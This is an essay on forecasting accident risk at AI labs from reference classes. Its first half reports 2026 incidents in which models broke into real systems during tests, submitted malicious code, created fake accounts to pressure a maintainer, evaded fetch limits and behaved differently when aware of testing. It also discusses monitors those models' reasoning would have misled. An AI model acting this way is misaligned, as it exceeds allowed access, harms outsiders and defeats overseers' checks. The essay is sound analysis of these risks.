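A reactor engineer can calculate what an overheating core will do, but labs learn much of what their models will do by testing them, and the tests can miss a lot. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

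By September 2026, when Anthropic published a longer investigation, it knew of four such incidents. In each one, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real.

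The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the target was real, the model generally carried on unless the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present."

The same model caused trouble in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards to find out what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment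 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that nobody was harmed but calls the incident serious.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, although Mythos 5 was the clearest case. So we can't assume that a model will avoid an action just because it correctly says the action would cause harm.

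Newer models seem to do better. In Anthropic's simulation of its earlier incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two later models. But the later models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If it is awareness, the models may behave worse outside the laboratory than they did in these tests.

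Some results are more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a lab, and found no confirmed case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". That rating covered the models in use in the summer of 2025. The incidents a year later involved mostly newer models, so a rating like this may go out of date quickly.

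### Whether small failures give warning

The labs have had many small failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a data restriction, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company considered the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

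Airlines learn a lot from faults that hurt nobody, so an airline would value reports like these. But NASA also had years of reports on damaged shuttle seals. Anthropic had described milder forms of the July behavior in documents accompanying earlier models, including one case where a model justified price fixing in a business simulation. The company says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known problems could be. This is a little like the shuttle's history, with the important difference that the lab got its more serious warning without anyone dying.

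Small failures are most useful for predicting large ones when both have the same causes. If a model attacks the wrong computer while trying to finish a task, we may learn something about a model that does more damage for the same reason, but very little about one that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction. No one has seen that happen outside an experiment, so we don't know whether there would be any warning.

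### Competition and the ability to stop

Kroll and his co-authors compare AI development with past disasters and list a constant rush among the conditions that lead to accidents. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which comes from an industry that is normally a model of safety. They write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities on the plane. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version had important differences that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. Boeing had in effect put its new plane in the wrong reference class, and it had a commercial reason to do so.

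Competition can also undo the benefits of safety work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Stafford and colleagues' model of a technology race, in which investing in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is greatest when the competitors are closely matched. This result is theoretical, and a lab's safety research could still reduce the total risk if it made each release safer by enough to outweigh the effect of faster releases.

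Whether a lab can stop depends on what it has to stop. Ending a single test is easy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A lab can also withdraw a model from customers if it runs the model on its own computers, though this costs money.

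Stopping development altogether is much harder. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have weakened or voided pledges to stop unilaterally. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. A lab that stopped alone might lose customers and staff to companies that kept going, whereas an aircraft carrier in peacetime can stop launching planes without losing anything to a rival carrier.

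Technology companies have one established method for making themselves slow down. In site reliability engineering, which Google helped to develop, managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service exceeds this "error budget", engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Managers can usually overrule them, but Kroll and colleagues explain that the method is designed to discourage this. A lab could commit itself to delaying a release after a certain number of serious test failures. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, which is that downtime quickly costs a company money, so preventing it is good for business. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think outsiders have to impose the limit.

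### Who can check what the labs say

For now, outsiders see much less of a frontier lab than of an airline. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous independent scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information. When a company gives an assessor more access, it can often influence when the work happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

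The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first roughly matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors would get more private information and look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. If this is right, no audit available today could assure us that a lab isn't doing what Theranos did, though a good one might still catch it.

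Several co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and might benefit from more auditing, but they also point out its limits. Audit results can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, and an auditor who depends on the company for payment has a conflict of interest, as Arthur Andersen did. The co-authors also cite evidence that outside testing helps. In some models, British and American government testers found safety problems that the developers fixed before release.

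Anthropic's risk reports show what outside reviewers can and can't do. The company published its 2025 report together with an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it would show some outside reviewers the redacted passages of an April 2026 update and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. In November 2026, METR concluded that the company's August report had understated how much its AI progress was accelerating.

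An auditor as compliant as Enron's probably wouldn't have published that. But METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence it can't see.

The law now gives outsiders some power over the labs. California's statute requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though each company still writes its own. A nuclear regulator is stricter, because it expects an operator to show that the risk stays below a preset limit. Hatz reports that some researchers want the same rule for AI, which they call "affirmative safety", and notes that the European Union's AI Act draws more on product safety law than on nuclear regulation.

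The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible violations and wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An investigation isn't evidence that either company broke the law. It matters to the comparison with Enron because a subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would never show a friendly auditor. A public report card such as the Future of Life Institute's can compare what companies promise, but its publisher can't compel them to hand over documents.

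### How to read a disclosed incident

When a lab announces that its model broke into someone's computer, critics see a company that can't control its technology. Defenders see openness like that on an aircraft carrier, where even a junior sailor can report a problem. Both can be right, and we may not be able to tell from the announcement alone which view should count for more.

Suppose a careful lab has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident in a year and would disclose it 90 percent of the time. A careless lab has a 60 percent chance of an incident but would disclose it only 30 percent of the time. The probability that each announces an incident is

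careful: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
careless: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the announcement is no evidence of which kind of lab made it. If a law made both labs disclose 90 percent of their incidents, the careless lab's chance of announcing one would rise to 0.54, three times the careful lab's. Mandatory reporting therefore makes incident counts a better measure of safety, but a company gets less credit for candor when the law requires it to disclose.

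The circumstances of a disclosure, such as how quickly the company noticed the incident, are more informative than the disclosure itself. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, when it was collecting records for METR. Its July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that should have been included. Each test run in which a model attacked a real system had lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. These facts count against the company's monitoring, whatever we think of its honesty.

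After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. We can get a rough idea of how many remain hidden from a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some, then see how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. The July search found three incidents, and the larger one found four, including those three, so the estimated total is

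3 × 4 / 3 = 4.

That agrees with the company's count, but the method assumes that an incident missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Both searches used AI to read the transcripts. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Both searches could have missed other incidents for similar reasons.

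A second circumstance is whether the company publishes things that make it look worse. Anthropic does well here. It withdrew the milder explanation it gave in July, released the transcript of the worst case, and gave METR access to records and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the model's conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty". Enron's leaders, by contrast, hid their losses until journalists and investors began to ask questions.

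How soon the people affected find out also matters. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's report didn't name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. By then Anthropic had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

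An organization can also make bad news disappear by changing how it judges risk, without hiding the news from the public or punishing the person who brought it. Kroll and colleagues describe how risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. A lab could do the same by loosening a safety threshold just as a model was about to cross it. California requires companies to publish and justify changes to their frameworks, which makes this easier to spot.

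To tell openness from failure more reliably, we could ask labs to decide beforehand which events they will report, as the researcher Ortega recommends in work that Hatz reviews. A lab then couldn't report only the incidents that make it look responsible. We could also check whether the same kind of incident kept happening after a lab said it had fixed the cause. Airlines have many small accidents, but they rarely let one cause produce a long series of them.

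### What transfers from older industries

Kroll and colleagues object to the idea that AI is so new that safety must be reinvented. In their view, safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines, and studies of earlier disasters have taught us a lot about such systems. A model can pass every benchmark and still be unsafe if managers can ignore the results, or if a hospital relies on an overworked nurse to catch the model's mistakes. Engineers in other fields have also dealt with software that behaved in surprising ways, so surprising behavior alone doesn't indicate a new kind of hazard.

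Kroll and colleagues set aside the possibility that AI itself could be the disaster, which they think distracts from harms already happening. Their argument is therefore strongest for accidents and everyday harms. Someone could accept all of it and still think superintelligence would be different.

They also warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install. For example, experiments with an appointed devil's advocate have found limited effects when the others know the dissent isn't sincere. Allowing staff to raise concerns isn't enough unless managers have agreed beforehand to act on certain ones, so that each concern doesn't start a new argument. By that standard, a lab's published threshold matters more than its open-door policy, provided the lab keeps to it.

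Raemon is more doubtful about what transfers from high reliability organizations. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* points out that air traffic control, nuclear power and hospitals, unlike research, repeat roughly the same task with the same goal, and mistakes usually show up quickly. Raemon suggests that designing new aircraft may be a better comparison for AI than daily work on an aircraft carrier, but hadn't found a good account of how aircraft designers achieve their results.

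Deference to expertise, one of the usual principles, could even backfire, because the person who knows most about building a powerful model may not be the best judge of whether it is dangerous.

Hospitals offer some evidence that an organization can deliberately become more reliable. Raemon cites a hospital program where serious safety events reportedly fell to zero over nine years. Raemon finds this hard to believe, partly because the program counted an event only if it departed from the "standard of care", a vague concept. Even if the number is right, it is weak evidence about a lab that might need years to discover that it had trained a model badly, because hospitals learn quickly when a patient gets worse.

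Raemon later spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't emphasize high reliability more, but the effort petered out. Anthropic later adopted a scaling policy that reminded Raemon of safety levels in biology laboratories, though Raemon remained unsure whether it had real force or was mostly for show.

Scholars have studied the comparison with nuclear technology most systematically. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. These works commonly mention large differences, including that software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed and why, and makes ambitious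 proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI because of a difference between the two.

This defense works for policy, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. We can learn from a failed treaty even if AI is very unlike uranium, but we can borrow a failure rate from nuclear power only if the causes of failure are similar. Hatz also shows that "the nuclear analogy" covers many different things, from the secrecy of the Manhattan Project to the regulation of power stations. The Manhattan Project might inform a forecast about leaks from a lab, and power stations might inform one about accidents, but neither gives us a failure rate for nuclear technology in general.

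### The objection that AI acts on its own

Some people think every comparison fails because an AI model can act on its own. A model might look for a way around its safeguards, or behave differently when it's being watched. A valve does neither, so engineers can test it one day and expect it to behave the same way the next.

The 2026 incidents give this objection some support. Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, whereas a rubber seal can't mislead an inspector. If models also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, a clean test record is weaker evidence for a model than for a machine part. Two of the six features would then apply differently to models, because small failures may no longer give warning and the ability to stop may depend on whether the model interferes.

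But people act on their own too, and organizations have long had to manage them. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update describes the risk that a model could use its access within an organization to exploit its systems or manipulate its decisions. Banks and intelligence agencies are familiar with the same problem among employees. Autonomy may therefore point to another reference class, organizations that have to guard against trusted insiders. This class also includes cases of fraud, so the comparison with FTX is relevant in a way its critics may not expect, because the model can be compared to the dishonest executive.

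The older comparisons also explain much of what went wrong in 2026. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to evade oversight. An unnoticed internet connection is the kind of fault safety engineers have dealt with for decades. OpenAI described its own July incident in more alarming terms, warning that capable agents can now collaborate through channels nobody approved.

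The comparison with employees gets worse as models become more capable. A bank can't make ten thousand copies of a clerk overnight, and its auditors are roughly as clever as the people they audit. A lab will be able to copy a superintelligence that quickly, and its auditors will be less clever than it is. The objection is therefore much stronger when applied to human extinction than to the accidents of the next few years.

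Anyone who fully accepts that AI is unlike everything else also has to give up the comparisons that support their own side. We could learn no more about AI from the inventors who poisoned themselves than from the airlines. We would have to rely on arguments about how such systems work, and we would be very uncertain whether those arguments are right.

### Why one class may not fit every lab

The labs differ on several of the six features, most clearly in the ability to stop. A company that runs its models on its own computers can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can't get them back once others have copied them. DeepSeek and Mistral have released models this way. For these releases, a better comparison may be a manufacturer that can't recall its product.

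The labs' parent companies have also handled bad news and reliability differently. Kroll and colleagues recall that Meta's former chief operating officer named a conference room "Only Good News", and that Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company ignored its own research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Google, which owns DeepMind, helped create the practice of delaying new features when a service becomes unreliable. These examples come from social media and web services, so they are weak evidence about either company's AI research, but they suggest that Meta and Google might deserve different starting estimates of the risk of failure.

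OpenAI has responded to its incident by changing its rules. The blogger thezvi quotes the company as saying that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and needs an approach that goes beyond its existing safety framework. A forecaster should give OpenAI more credit for this if the new requirements delay a release that the old ones would have allowed.

Differences between models can be as large as differences between companies. AISI ran its test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs the model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, in 43 attempts (21 percent). If those attempts were part of the 122, the other models took such action in only 1 of 79 runs (about 1 percent), though some of them may have been less capable of causing trouble. In Anthropic's own simulation, its later models were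 also much less likely than Mythos 5 to cause harm, so even one company's record may not describe its next release.

We should also be careful about ranking the labs by their known incidents. Most of the incidents described here involve Anthropic's models, partly because Anthropic published so many of them. A lab with no incidents to report may be safer, or it may not have looked for them.

When a single lab could cause a disaster, the least careful lab matters most. Suppose four labs each have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a fifth has an 8 percent chance. The average is 2 percent, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 64 percent. Making the fifth lab as careful as the others would lower this to 22 percent, while removing all the risk from the other four would lower it only to 57 percent.

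## Combining several comparisons into one estimate

No group of past organizations resembles the frontier labs in every way that matters, so a forecaster has good reason to use several. Researchers have tested methods for combining them, using business deals, films and political conflicts as test cases, and the results have mostly been encouraging, but AI labs are a harder case.

### Experiments with analogies

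People who forecast by comparison often use very few cases. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major film studio usually predicted a film's revenue from one earlier film and had never used more than two.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested broader comparisons in two studies. The first involved private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them later at a profit. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Michael Mauboussin*, an extract from an investment strategist's handbook of base rates, the investors estimated the return on a deal they were considering, then recalled two similar deals and wrote down what those had earned. On average they expected almost 30 percent from the new deal, while the old ones had earned close to 20 percent. No one expected the new deal to earn less than the old ones, and over 80 percent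 of those who expected it to earn more lowered their forecast when they had the chance.

*Bias Busters* describes what seems to be the same experiment but gives a median forecast of about 50 percent, more than double the return on the most similar investments. Neither account includes the new deals' actual returns. Lovallo and colleagues conclude that a reference class performs better than a few familiar analogies, but the published figures show only that looking at past deals made investors less optimistic.

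The film study did check forecasts against results. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain that ordinary moviegoers read short summaries of 19 new films and rated how similar each was to earlier ones. The researchers then took an average of the earlier films' revenues, giving more weight to the more similar films. If s is a film's similarity score and y its revenue, the forecast is

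(s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + s₃y₃ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …).

Suppose three earlier films earned $20 million, $60 million and $200 million, and their similarity scores are 8, 4 and 1. The simple average is $93 million, but the average weighted by similarity is $46 million, because the $200 million film is the least similar.

These forecasts were on average twice as accurate as expert opinion and standard regression, and especially good at identifying films that would earn little. Someone could try this with AI labs by asking people with no stake in the argument to rate descriptions of past organizations, with the names and outcomes removed.

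Structured analogies is another method that separates judging the comparisons from making the forecast. Green explains in *Structured analogies in forecasting* that experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate how similar each one is to the new case, and match each one's outcome to one of the new case's possible outcomes. An administrator then works out the forecast from their answers, which makes it harder for an expert to ignore an inconvenient case.

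Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the method on eight conflicts. Unaided experts predicted the decisions correctly 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while experts using structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. The figure rose to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. These experts may have known more, so we can't credit the method with the whole improvement. It also wasn't clearly the best method available. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, structured analogies reduced error by 39 percent when experts had at least two analogies, but a type of role playing had reduced it by 47 percent in an earlier study.

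The Good Judgment Project ran a larger experiment during four forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. It randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to at most an hour of training on topics such as comparison classes, base rates and common biases. Each year the volunteers could answer 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

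The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80 percent chance scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08, while someone who gave it a 50 percent chance scores 0.5. The people with this training did 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent better than the control group in the four years.

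In the experiment's last year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a statistically significant link to better scores. But forecasters chose when to use them, and the more careful ones may have done so more often. In the first year, another group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and improved by 11 percent. The experiment is good evidence that a little training helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of base rates.

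### How far these tests are from the labs

All of these methods had quick results or many past cases to draw on. A studio learns within months how a film has done, and can compare it with thousands of older films. A forecast about a serious accident at one of a few labs may take a decade to check.

Most research on forecasting by human judgment covers political questions that resolve within two years, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They cite one study in which experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years on some types of question, though the experts were much less accurate than over shorter periods. That gives some reason not to rely on base rates alone for distant events.

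Brier scores are also poor at separating forecasts of rare disasters. If a disaster doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1 percent chance scores 0.0002, and someone who gave it a 0.1 percent chance scores 0.000002. Both scores are excellent, even though the first person thought the disaster was ten times as likely.

Courtney and colleagues nevertheless recommend using past cases when managers can neither explain what causes success nor predict the range of outcomes. For example, they suggest that McDonald's, faced with a backlash over obesity, could study the tobacco, gambling and firearms industries. The labs' situation is more like this than like predicting film revenue, but the film study doesn't show how well the method works in such cases.

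Revenue is one area where we can begin to test the outside view on the labs themselves. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026) compared OpenAI's five-year revenue projection with 75 years of data on American public companies and gave it a low probability of success. *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), published three months later, added that past results do not rule out such growth.

The five years aren't over, but the early results favor the exception. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* explains that a software company's growth usually levels off a year or two after it finds a successful product. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 200 to 300 percent in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800 percent, and Anthropic's then tripled in a single quarter of 2026. Ordinary software companies were a poor guide to the labs' growth, but they could still be a better guide to other things, such as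 how often a company misleads its investors.

### How superforecasters and AI experts used base rates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-term questions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and neither group persuaded the other much.

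Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, to find out why they disagreed. The participants spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, arguing and forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Eight weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, though its size isn't surprising because the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly.

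The skeptics and the concerned group started from different comparisons. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group thought of what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

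Neither comparison has an obvious rate. The arrival of humans could count as one case, one per continent, or thousands if we count every species that people encountered. One concerned participant did lower a forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose. Of the other five who lowered theirs, three cited the political response to AI instead.

The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, or a similar organization, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1 percent. Its absence would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25 to about 23 percent. The researchers expected that learning whether the finding had occurred would remove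 only about 5 percent of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. But both groups had underestimated AI progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress on AI benchmarks that occurred, and experts had given it 24.6 percent.

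This counts against using "the world usually changes slowly" to predict what AI will be able to do. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because AI could improve quickly and still be safe. The AI questions also weren't independent tests, since one burst of progress could make a cautious forecaster wrong on all of them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. We want to estimate the probability that, within ten years, a particular lab will have a serious accident that harms outsiders. We have three reference classes, and we know how often members of each have had this kind of accident.

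| Reference class | Annual rate | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young companies racing to sell a poorly understood technology | 7% | 51.6% |
| Established companies in hazardous industries | 1% | 9.6% |
| Strictly controlled programs, such as a nuclear navy | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The ten-year risk for the first class is 1 − 0.93^10, and we get the others in the same way. We then give each class a weight, which is our probability that the lab's true accident rate is the rate for that class. The weights have to add up to 1. A pessimist who chooses weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets

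0.6 × 0.516 + 0.3 × 0.096 + 0.1 × 0.005 ≈ 0.34.

An optimist who reverses the weights, to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, gets 8 percent. Equal weights give 21 percent. The pessimist and the optimist agree on all the accident rates, but their estimates differ by a factor of four.

With equal weights, the first class accounts for about 17 of the estimate's 21 percentage points. Making the nuclear navy's class ten times as dangerous would raise the estimate by less than two points, while halving the annual rate in the first class would lower it to 13 percent. So it is much more useful to investigate how dangerous the first class is, and whether the lab belongs in it, than to measure the navy's record more exactly.

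Suppose an inspector discovers that the lab took months to notice a dangerous action by one of its models. We think the chance of such a discovery would be 80 percent if the lab belonged with the first class, 40 percent if it belonged with the second, and 20 percent if it belonged with the third. These probabilities are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each weight by the matching number in this ratio and rescale the results to add up to 1. Equal weights become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the estimate rises from 21 to 32 percent.

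| Starting weights | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 34% | 42% |
| Equal | 21% | 32% |
| Optimist: 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 8% | 17% |

The optimist's estimate doubles but is still below the initial equal-weight estimate. The gap between the optimist and the pessimist stays at about 25 percentage points. Similarly, in the 2023 study, the same finding by METR would have worried people in both groups without bringing them to agreement.

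Similarly, if the lab went ten years without a serious accident, someone who began with equal weights would shift them toward the safer classes, and their estimate for the next ten years would be 14 percent.

### Mistakes in combining rates

The inspector's discovery can count only once. Someone who had already heard about the slow response might have chosen weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 because of it. If they then updated on the inspector's report, the weights would become 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21, and the estimate would reach 41 percent without any new information. People can easily make this mistake, since they usually choose their weights after years of reading about the labs. Treating five news articles about one incident as separate evidence can cause the same problem.

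The rates also have to measure the same outcome over the same kind of exposure. If we averaged the 10 percent fraud rate for large companies with the accident rate for civil nuclear reactors, we would get about 5 percent, which isn't the probability of any particular event. To include the fraud cases in our example, we would first have to estimate how often companies like Enron have serious accidents that harm outsiders.

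Averaging two rates may be wrong even when they are for the same outcome. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* describes a disagreement over whether Ghislaine Maxwell, who was in jail awaiting trial, would survive until January 2021. One forecaster started from the death rate for American women of 58, about 0.3 percent. The commenter objected that most of the danger wasn't from natural causes. Natural death and violent death are separate risks, so we should combine them instead of averaging. If a lab has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident from a software fault and an independent 5 percent chance of one from an employee's mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 percent. The average would be 7.5 percent, which is less than the risk from software alone.

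In the example, we also assumed that the lab resembles one of our three classes. We could instead reserve a weight of 0.2 for the possibility that it resembles none of them. If we divide the other 0.8 equally among the three classes and know nothing about the risk for a lab that resembles none of them, the estimate could be anywhere from 16 to 36 percent.

Another commenter pointed out that nobody has a complete list of possible classes, so the few that come to mind are a biased selection. Classes can also overlap. If we had split the young companies into "startups" and "fast-growing technology firms" and given all four classes equal weight, we would have raised the estimate from 21 to 28 percent by counting mostly the same companies twice.

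The essay's author replied that weights are better than nothing but a causal model is more useful. We might estimate that a lab has 20 minor incidents a year, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a serious accident. The ten-year risk is then 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. We could use airlines to estimate how often minor incidents become serious, without assuming that labs are like airlines in any other way. But the model wouldn't cover an accident unlike any minor incident.

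### Whether the numbers are too precise

A critic could say that an estimate of 34 percent makes guesswork look like measurement. We chose the classes and the weights, and different choices would have given a very different answer.

More elaborate calculations can make this worse. *Multitudinous outside views* describes people who forecast COVID deaths by simulating an epidemic a hundred times with slightly different rates of spread. The narrow range of results made the forecasters more confident, but all the simulations shared assumptions that failed when schools reopened or treatments improved. A forecaster who varied the weights in our example a hundred times could make the same mistake by never questioning the three classes.

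The usual reply is that we need a way to state our beliefs even when no good reference class exists. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that people already have to act on judgments about events such as a war with North Korea, and that Bayesian methods let them express those judgments as probabilities. Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. The optimist and the pessimist in our example might both say there is "a real risk" of an accident and never discover that one means 8 percent and the other 34 percent.

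Writing down the numbers also helps our optimist and pessimist see where they disagree. They accept the same accident rate for the navy, so they can focus on why the pessimist gives the lab six times the optimist's probability of belonging with the reckless young companies. They might find that they disagree about whether outside inspectors have any real power over the lab, which they could investigate.

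This reply works only if people publish the classes, rates and weights along with the result. If someone quotes only the 34 percent, the critic is right, because readers can't tell that another reasonable choice of weights would have given 8 percent.
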